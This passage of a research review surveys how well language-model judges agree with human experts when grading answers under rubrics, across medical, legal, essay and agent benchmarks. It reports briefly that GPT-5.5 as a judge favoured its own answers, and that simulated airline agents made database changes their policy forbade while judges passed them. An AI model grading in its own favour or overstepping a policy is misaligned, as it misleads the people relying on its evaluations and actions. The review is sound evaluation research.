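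To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three language models mark which criteria were present in answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent" verdicts, so the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
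| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The two best judges are slightly ahead of the experts on kappa and slightly behind on macro F1, so the judges and experts are about level. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper. If half the criteria were present, two graders with a kappa of 0.60 would still disagree on one criterion in five. The comparison also counts all criteria equally, whereas a mistake on an essential one can change a task's score ten times as much as a mistake on a minor one.

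Experts can approve a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In PRBench, a separate check found 93.9% agreement that the criteria were valid, but the two graders' kappa for whether answers met them was only 0.59.

Agreement is much higher when the criteria leave almost nothing to interpret. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has criteria about calculated values, required fields and formatting. Human raters had a kappa of 0.996 with each other, and the judge had a kappa of 0.911 with them. In raw agreement, the judge reached 96.2% and the humans 99.8%, so the paper describes the judge as matching 96.4% of the human level. The gap looks much larger when measured by disagreements, since the judge differed from a person on 3.8% of verdicts and people differed from each other on 0.2%. The judge is still far more dependable here than one that matches the experts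 on PRBench.

*ShellBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks such as writing a reply or editing a file, and each of its criteria is a short true/false statement. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of the sampled verdicts, with a kappa of 0.75. The annotators confirmed its passes more often (186 of 198) than its fails (64 of 80), and on safety criteria they confirmed only 10 of 17 fails.

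A judge can also do badly on one criterion without the overall figure showing it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three judges apply seven criteria to replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as whether the reply endorsed a delusion. The judges' overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75. Their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

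### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, applies the same approach to 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for what the next reply should contain or avoid and gave each one positive or negative points. GPT-4.1 checks the reply against one criterion at a time. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points it could have earned.

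Arora and colleagues tested the grader on 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply refers an emergency to urgent care. Physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 reply-criterion pairs. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against these verdicts was 0.709. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their verdicts, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of 0.44.

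Individual physicians agree with their colleagues no better than a language-model judge does. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.672 for physicians compared with the others who graded the same reply, and 0.698 for the judge Gemma 4 31B. But judges that agree with physicians to a similar degree can give different scores. On the consensus criteria, Gemma scored one model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

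*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined why the physicians disagreed, which they did in 22.5% of cases. With 77% of verdicts positive, that corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, the criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria explained very little of the disagreement.

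Missing context and ambiguous wording mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation had either problem, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Better-specified conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explains only about 3% of its variation. Some of the rest could come from physicians grading inconsistently, which Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure because no physician graded the same case twice.

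HealthBench's own figures suggest that its grader could score higher, although the paper argues that disagreement between physicians probably caps the score at about its present level. Nearly all cases had two physicians, and when the two disagree, any verdict matches one of them and contradicts the other. A grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would have a macro F1 of at least 0.80, however it voted on the split cases. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so it must also have contradicted many pairs who agreed, although some of those pairs may have agreed by chance.

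The check also covers only a small part of the grader's work. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench to Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. The physicians' verdicts on the 34 shared criteria don't test how well GPT-4.1 applies these specific ones. Human agreement may be somewhat higher on the specific criteria than on the shared ones. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, and pairs of physicians grading replies to them reached a kappa of 0.51.

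Results in other languages are similar. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with physician-written criteria, tested GPT-5.1 on 82,500 verdicts and found a macro F1 of 0.78 against one group of physicians and 0.74 against another.

### When the human figure is low

In the simplified case used above, with independent errors and equally many good and bad answers, a judge that matches people at a kappa of 0.80 is wrong about 5% of the time, while one that matches them at 0.40 is wrong about 18% of the time. PRBench's kappa of 0.60 corresponds to an error rate of about 11%. The true error rates could be higher if judges and people share mistakes.

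Low agreement between human markers can also make a judge look better than qualified people. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) compared models with human markers on 291 criterion marks. Pairs of human markers had an average quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.55, while the best model, after tuning, reached 0.73 with the official examiner. According to the paper, the model's score measures agreement with one marking standard. A tuned model can learn an examiner's habits, which the other markers had no reason to share. Even an untuned model reached 0.60, although it gave exactly the examiner's mark only 28.5% of the time.

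Comparing judges with the average of the experts' ratings makes the judges' lead over the experts look larger. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how far emotional-support replies endorsed the user's view, and their weighted kappa with each other was 0.40. Two language-model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average rating. A third expert of the same quality should reach a little under 0.5 with that average, so averaging explains part of the gap. The small sample could explain the rest, because with 60 replies the interval for the experts' own kappa ran from 0.04 to 0.64.

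When experts disagree, a judge's measured agreement can depend on which expert it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 on 50 replies to medical questions. With the stricter clinician, the judge GPT-5.5 had a kappa of only 0.26 and passed 17 replies that the clinician had failed. Grok had a kappa of 0.55 with the same clinician, though the intervals for both judges were wide.

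### Where judges fall short of specialists

A detailed rubric doesn't guarantee that a judge uses the scale as people do. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven judges with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, using a 22-item, 100-point rubric.

| Judge | Correlation with teaching assistants | Average difference in marks |
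|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | −6.3 |

The judge with the highest correlation marked projects 41 points too low, and the one with the lowest correlation was closest on average. The judges used a slightly modified rubric and had no report of how the students' code ran, which may explain some of the harshness. The models are recent and mostly strong, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

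Asking experts whether they accept a judge's grades is a much weaker check than having them grade independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers to business cases themselves, then reviewed the judge's grading and found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. But the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was only 0.54, and the two were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders. Similar caution applies to *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), where clinicians fully agreed with 94.1% of a judge's matches between a model's consultation template and a specialist's, because they were reviewing matches the judge had already proposed.

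Without a rubric or a reference answer, specialists and judges can rank systems quite differently. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers from four systems to questions that doctors had asked in practice. The physicians compared the answers on accuracy, usefulness and three other qualities. Three of the systems then made the same comparisons as judges. The average Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last, but as a judge it strongly favoured its own answers.

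The judges and physicians generally agreed that OpenEvidence was the best system. The company behind it also supplied the questions and sent out the survey, and about half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. Weighted kappa among the physicians was only 0.09 to 0.38, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with any one of them. Four systems make only six pairs, so a few close results could change tau a good deal.

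The gap was smaller in *GDPval* (2025), where professionals spent over an hour on each comparison of work from their own occupation, such as reports and presentations. A judge model trained for the purpose agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures are modest, since guessing would give about 50%.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge's agreement with itself is much easier to measure than its agreement with experts, since it takes only a second run. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows that self-agreement can reveal little on a long, open task. AI agents handled 2,160 simulated requests to an airline or a shop, such as cancelling a booking, and could change the company's database. The benchmark compared the final database and the agent's actions with a known correct result. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, instead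 read the conversation and the agent's actions to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations, but matched the benchmark on only 56.2%.

| | Benchmark passed | Benchmark failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge failed | 17 | 78 |

These counts give a kappa of 0.07, so the judge was barely better than a rule that passed everything. Such a rule would agree with the benchmark 53.4% of the time and with itself 100% of the time. The judge's errors were stable, so running it again would not have revealed them.

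The benchmark itself could have been wrong. An earlier benchmark of the same kind, τ-bench, does not check a company rule that agents must not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 conversations in which a Claude agent had reached the correct result, and cited this rule in 31.7% of them. It never cited the rule in rejecting successful conversations by a GPT-4o agent. A developer who relied on the judge would have picked the agent with the worse results, partly because the judge applied a rule that the benchmark did not.

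Im and a colleague therefore labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched theirs in 81.8% of cases, and the judge's verdict matched in 58.4%. Always answering "correct" would have matched in 56.8%. Even people found it hard to judge whether the agent had followed company policy, and the two labelers' kappa on this question was 0.31 after they met to align their criteria.

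In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. The judge passed all 11, perhaps because the conversations ended politely. The main experiment had shortened long conversations, so Im repeated the test on the full text, with and without the policy document, and with stronger judges.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
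|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judges. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the entirely correct conversations, so it was no better at distinguishing good conversations from bad ones.

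A simple rule that used no language model also caught all 11. It flagged a conversation if the agent had changed the database when the task called for no change, or had made no change when one was needed. It was bound to catch all 11, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none, and the rule flags every such case. People thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database in 53 conversations, and the rule caught 24 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, but it failed 11 of the fully correct conversations, while the rule failed only 2. In most of the errors the rule missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

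## Experiments that change the rubric, the scale or the answer format

Studies that compare judges with experts differ from one another in their tasks, raters, rubrics and judge models, so they can't show which constraint produces the agreement. To find out, researchers have to keep the outputs and judges the same and change one thing at a time. Several experiments do this or come close.

### The same answers under different rubrics

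In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five model judges and three people per answer apply the same three rubrics to 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The task quality rubric covers whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. The other two, which the researchers class as subjective, cover linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content). The table gives the average correlation between pairs of individual raters.

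| Rubric | Judge–judge | Judge–human | Human–human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did, but agreed much less with the people. Comparing each judge with the average of the three people would raise the task quality figure to 0.519 and make the judges look better than the people.

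Human raters also agreed with each other more on task quality, so part of the judges' improvement comes from more consistent human ratings. We can correct for this by treating the human–human correlation as the reliability of one person's rating. The judges' correlation with the raters' shared view is then 0.61 for task quality, 0.35 for linguistic acceptability and 0.40 for hallucinations, so most of the difference remains.

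The answers were identical across rubrics, so their length and topic can't explain the difference. Linguistic acceptability and task quality also use the same three-point scale. The most likely explanation is that raters can check task quality against something. But task quality was the only checkable rubric in the study, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe their claim as predictive, not causal. "Subjective" is also an awkward label for hallucination, because whether an answer contains invented facts is a factual question, though raters may be unable to settle it without a reference answer.

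Averaging the judges' scores helped on all three rubrics. On task quality, two judges together matched the human raters as closely as another person did. On the other two rubrics, all five judges together did not reach that level, and the researchers project that adding any number of similar judges would not be enough. For hallucinations, the projected shortfall is tiny, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.43 compared with 0.44 for a person.

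*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger difference between criteria. It compared two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the median rating of three experts on 320 news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

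A judge that is consistently too harsh can get a negative alpha even if it ranks the summaries well. This may have happened here, because the judges' rubric asked for text without formatting problems and every summary in the benchmark is in lower case. But this can't be the full explanation, because crowd workers who rated the same benchmark years earlier also disagreed with the experts on fluency, with an alpha of −0.39.

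The judges' internal activations predicted the experts' fluency ratings better than their scores did. Haldar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on those activations, and it reached an alpha of 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Fitting the judges' scores to the experts' ratings in the same way also improved agreement, but by less. At least some of the disagreement on fluency therefore arose when the judges converted those activations into scores.

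### Removing the rubric or the reference answer

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested what a rubric and a reference answer contribute by taking each one away. They used BiGGen Bench, which covers nine kinds of open-ended task, including reasoning and tool use. Each question comes with hand-written criteria, a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserves a 5. The table shows how the judges' scores, averaged over five runs, correlated with human scores.

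| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference answer for both judges, though the two partly substitute for each other. Adding a reference answer raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.10 without criteria but by only 0.03 with them. For Llama, the weaker judge, the gains were 0.21 and 0.06. On tasks like these, a developer who can provide only one of the two should probably write the criteria. This could easily be different for factual questions with a single right answer, where the reference answer is nearly all a judge needs.

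GPT-4o's self-consistency did not reflect these differences. Its alpha across five runs stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 in all four conditions, even as its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.49.

Describing only scores 1 and 5 in the rubric worked about as well as describing all five. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before the score made almost no difference when the model had both the criteria and the reference answer (0.666 with reasoning and 0.664 without), but it helped when the model had neither (0.487 with reasoning and 0.422 without).

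A structured rubric also raised agreement with human raters in *iRULER*, a system that gives writers feedback on their drafts. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 96 student essays on a 100-point scale with two prompts. One asked for an overall score without giving any criteria. The other supplied a rubric with level descriptions for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use, and the total was a weighted sum of the four scores. Two experienced writing tutors also scored the essays. Quadratic weighted kappa with the tutors was 0.76 without the rubric and 0.88 with it.

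The tutors used the same rubric as the second judge, so the experiment shows the benefit of giving judges and people the same instructions, but not how much a detailed rubric would help if the people had scored the essays by overall impression. Adding up four scores may also have helped, since errors on single criteria partly cancel in the total. Kappa on the single criteria was only 0.53 to 0.73. When Bai and colleagues applied the rubric to 640 essays that other experts had scored for an existing dataset, kappa for the total was 0.68.

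When the judge has a reference answer to a factual question, the rest of the prompt seems to matter much less. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions matched the reference answers. They also varied the detail of the prompt and the amount of reasoning, which made 60 set-ups. All 60 gave the same verdict on 429 answers, and average accuracy was 96.5%. That accuracy is somewhat circular, because people decided the correct verdict for only 47 answers, and for the other 553 it was whatever verdict at least 90% of the set-ups had given.

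The prompt did change what kind of mistakes the judges made. The share of errors that were false passes was 28.9 percentage points lower with the most detailed prompt than with the shortest.

### Examples, context and separate calls

Rubric designers often try to improve a judge by adding rated examples or by asking about one criterion at a time. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested these changes with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. The human ratings came from two existing datasets and stayed the same throughout. One dataset contained school essays on three topics, and the other contained model outputs that three experts had checked for instruction-following using a list of yes/no questions.

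In the basic version, the judge scored all the criteria in one call. A second version used a separate call for each criterion. A third kept the separate calls and added background information, where available, and three rated examples of high, medium and low quality. The table shows the change in Kendall's tau between the judge and human raters at each step. For the essays, the figure shown is the average over 13 combinations of topic and criterion, calculated from the published results.

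| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays: separate calls instead of one | +0.003 | +0.028 |
| Essays: adding context and examples | +0.052 | −0.005 |
| Following instructions: separate calls instead of one | +0.297 | +0.279 |
| Following instructions: adding context and examples | +0.007 | −0.019 |

Asking each yes/no question in a separate call raised tau from about 0.17 to 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. When the judges answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to something like confirmation bias, in which an early impression affects later answers, although they did not test that explanation directly. On the essays, separate calls had a small effect for Llama and almost none for GPT-4o.

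Context and examples improved GPT-4o's agreement on every essay criterion. They had no effect on Llama's agreement on average, and on one topic they significantly lowered it on three of five criteria. They barely affected either model on the yes/no questions, possibly because the examples of following instructions came with different yes/no questions, while the example essays answered the same question as the essay being graded. Using three examples for an overall essay score, instead of the original 10 to 18, lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two topics and raised it on the third.

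Breaking a judgement into parts did not reliably improve agreement with people. On the instruction task, both judges agreed with people more when they gave one overall score from 1 to 5 (0.54 and 0.47) than when they answered all the yes/no questions in one call, and slightly more than when they answered them in separate calls. The comparison is inexact because the judges' overall scores were compared with people's overall scores, and their yes/no answers with people's yes/no answers.

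Mukherjee and colleagues also tested human-rated examples, this time for judging health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Without examples, three open models had an average correlation of 0.081 with human scores for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Adding rated examples to the prompt raised the average to 0.122, but the correlation for completeness stayed about the same. They then fine-tuned one of the models, Sarvam-M, on human ratings and also gave it rated examples when judging. Its correlation improved on all four criteria and averaged 0.184, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5.

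Rescaling a fine-tuned judge's scores to match human ratings did not produce the same gain, so the examples must have done more than correct for harshness or leniency. How much more is unclear, because the researchers tried the combination only on Sarvam-M and the starting figure is an average of three models. The resulting correlation of 0.184 is also still very weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the human scores.

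### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Verga and colleagues found in their study of panels that wording can affect GPT-4's judgments a good deal. If several judges disagree about whether an output meets a criterion, the criterion may be ambiguous, and rewriting it might bring their judgments closer to those of people. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*, without using human ratings to rewrite the criteria.

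Their panel consisted of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They divided the rubrics into 75 clauses and had every judge apply each clause to a fifth of the items and give a short reason. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement. It could change up to half the clauses for any one quality, with a maximum of five. Its prompt contained the clause, the items the judges disagreed on, and the judges' reasons. If the judges had unanimously passed some items on a clause and unanimously failed others, the new version also included up to two pairs of these items as examples.

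Almost any edit that adds detail or examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the editor followed the same instructions to rewrite the same number of clauses (23), chosen at random from those it had left alone. They chose nine comparisons in advance and decided to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

The experiments used news summaries rated by three experts, physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, and conversations in which three people had rated the replies. The table shows how closely the panel's combined score agreed with people.

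| Benchmark and measure | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: alpha among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| Summaries: Kendall's tau with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench: alpha among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench: macro F1 with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Dialogue: alpha among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
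| Dialogue: Spearman's rho with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised alpha among the judges by 0.069 (interval 0.046 to 0.092). The gain over the control was 0.074, so the judges' disagreement had correctly shown which clauses they read differently. But their agreement with the experts did not detectably change (estimate −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021).

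The other two benchmarks gave null results. On HealthBench, the judges' agreement with each other did not detectably change. Their agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons. On dialogue, alpha among the judges rose by 0.027, which was below the threshold and also not significant after correction. Their agreement with people barely changed.

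The HealthBench test was weaker than the one on summaries. The editor changed only 5 of the 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the cases, and had no suitable examples to add to any of the five. On dialogue, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, so they had less room to improve.

A disputed clause has more than one reasonable reading, and an editor without human ratings can't know which one the experts meant. Suppose a rubric asks for "the important points" of an article, and some judges count background information while others don't. Rewriting the rubric to require background will make the judges agree more with each other, but if the experts cared only about the main event, some judges will then agree less with the experts.

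Judges agreed less with people when the disputed clauses were rewritten than when the others were. This held on all three benchmarks, but the differences were small (0.007 to 0.022) and all the intervals included zero. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. The findings come from one editor model, which belongs to the same family as three of the five judges and may have used wording that suits those three.

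One case from their preliminary checks shows that judges can misapply a criterion even when it isn't vague. A HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it asks no follow-up questions. Given a reply consisting only of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed, but marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. Rewording the criterion so that "met" means the reply does ask questions might avoid the confusion.

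### Dropping criteria instead of rewriting them

Another option is to remove the disputed criteria. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, give each criterion a measurability score based on the outputs for which all the judges return the same verdict:

measurability = (unanimous outputs + 1) / (all outputs + 2)

They keep the criterion if the result reaches a threshold, which is 0.80 in their strictest version. A criterion with unanimous verdicts on 15 of 18 outputs scores 16/20, which is exactly 0.80, so they keep it. The method needs at least three judges but no human ratings.

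On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, this filter raised the panel's kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. It did so only by removing criteria on which the panel did badly, whereas a better prompt would raise kappa by changing verdicts. The remaining rubric therefore measures less. On two sets of financial tasks, the same threshold kept 286 of 624 criteria in one set and 81 of 195 in the other. If the removed criteria are the ones that require professional judgement, the higher kappa will describe a narrower and easier evaluation.

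Across criteria, measurability was also only weakly correlated with human agreement on JudgmentBench (0.127), compared with 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks, where a language model produced the answer key. The judges also shared a bias that the filter did not remove. They marked criteria as met in 56% to 63% of cases, while people did so in 47%.

### The length of the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language-model judges rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the judges' average and the students' average.

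| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best results overall and on four of the six sets of items, and the 0–10 scale gave the worst results overall. But the differences between tasks are much larger than those between scales, and each set has only 25 items.

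The human raters changed scale along with the judges, so the lower agreement on 0–10 may have come from the humans. The six men agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836, compared with 0.904 on 0–5), while the six women agreed almost equally well on both (0.932 and 0.933). With groups this small, one or two erratic raters could explain the men's lower agreement. Five of the six judges had their lowest agreement on 0–10, but Li and colleagues compared them all with the same human scores, so the five results are not independent evidence.

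Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed the scale for the judges but not for the human raters. People had rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others from 1 to 7, and the judges used 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. After conversion to the seven-point scale, the typical error was 0.44 points on the two finer scales (0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and 0.55 on the two coarser ones. Rounding probably explains part of the difference, because the human scores were averages over 10 or 15 people and included fractions, while the judges' prompts for the coarser scales showed only whole numbers.

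The −3 to 3 scale led the judges to overrate toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Zero suggests "neutral" on this scale, but it is meant to be halfway between harmless and extremely toxic. Prompts that defined each score reduced the error. More detailed prompts also improved agreement with people on toxicity generally, raising alpha from 0.910 to 0.941, but made no difference on sentiment, where alpha was already 0.96. Toxicity was the less clear question, since people agreed with each other less on it (0.68) than on sentiment (0.86).

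A 0–5 scale that allows fractions is not really coarse, so these two experiments do not conflict. Both are compatible with letting judges give in-between scores. Yamauchi and colleagues found something similar on their five-point scale. The average of five GPT-4o runs, which can be fractional, had a correlation of 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.648 for the median of the same runs and 0.635 for a single run at the model's most deterministic setting.

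None of these experiments compares a pass/fail verdict with a longer scale on the same question. The instruction task used by Huynh and colleagues comes closest, but its yes/no version used different questions from the five-point one. Comparing kappas from separate studies can't replace such an experiment, because the number of categories affects kappa even when the judge stays the same. For example, suppose a judge's and a person's underlying opinions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. If each passes the half of the outputs they rate higher, their kappa is only 0.59.

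### The length of the answer

Judges often agree well with people on short answers, but this may not be due to the answers' length, because none of these experiments varied length while keeping the content and the rubric the same. The short answers in *Judge's Verdict* and the clinical flashcards also came with reference answers, and most had one correct meaning. Either feature could explain the agreement.

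Other results suggest that using short text does little by itself to improve agreement. Zhang and colleagues studied short film explanations, but GPT-4's ratings had little relation to users' own. Mukherjee and colleagues found that agreement differed greatly between rubrics applied to the same answers.

Length could still matter in other ways, since a judge may miss a detail in a long text or score an answer higher just for being long. To test this, researchers could write short and long versions of the same answers, with the same facts and mistakes, and have both people and judges grade each version using one rubric. If the judges agreed with people equally well on both, their performance on short answers would be due to the reference answer and the rubric.

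## Experiments that compare panels with single judges

A developer who has settled on a rubric has to decide how many judges should apply it. Experiments on this question seem to conflict, but they compared panels with different baselines, and their judges differed in strength, in how many mistakes they shared and in the material they were given. In 2024, three small models together agreed with people better than GPT-4 did. In 2026, nine newer models together did little or no better than the best of the nine.

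### Three small models against GPT-4

Verga and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work on panels cites. Their panel combined Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which together cost far less to run than GPT-4. The judges checked answers to factual questions against reference answers, and the panel decided by majority vote. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, on three sets of questions.

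| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets, at between one-eighth and one-seventh of the cost.

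GPT-4 was a weak single judge to compare with the panel, though. On every set, at least two of the small models scored higher than it did on their own. On Natural Questions, even a program that only checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the output did slightly better, with a kappa of 0.651. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of just comparing the two texts, so they tried different prompts. Without any example verdicts, its kappa on Natural Questions was 0.518. Examples raised it to 0.627, the figure in the table, and an added instruction not to overthink raised it to 0.725. That instruction closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and the panel, but it made GPT-3.5 much worse.

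The panel was also more consistent across the tested systems. On harder questions that take several steps to answer, the difference between a judge's pass rate for a system and the human pass rate had a standard deviation across systems of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This consistency helps when the aim is to rank systems. When the judges ranked chatbots, Kendall's tau with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes was 0.778 for the panel, 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4.

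### The average member and the best member

The panel's advantage over its own members was much smaller than its advantage over GPT-4. Its kappa was 0.02 to 0.03 above the members' average on each set of questions. Compared with the best member, its kappa was 0.014 higher on Natural Questions, 0.004 higher on TriviaQA and 0.006 lower on HotpotQA, where the best member was Claude 3 Haiku. Differences this small could easily change with another sample of answers.

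Kohli's main test compared a panel with its best member, using a larger and newer panel of nine judges that included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, the judges gave a one-word label for whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for an event. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the most common human label counted as correct. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among low, moderate and high human disagreement, so the sets contain many hard cases.

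A fourth test used RewardBench, where the judges pick the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The table compares the panel's accuracy with its best member's. It also gives the accuracy Kohli's simulations predicted for judges that had the same error rates as the real judges on easy and hard items but otherwise made independent errors.

| Dataset | Panel | Best member | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
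|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
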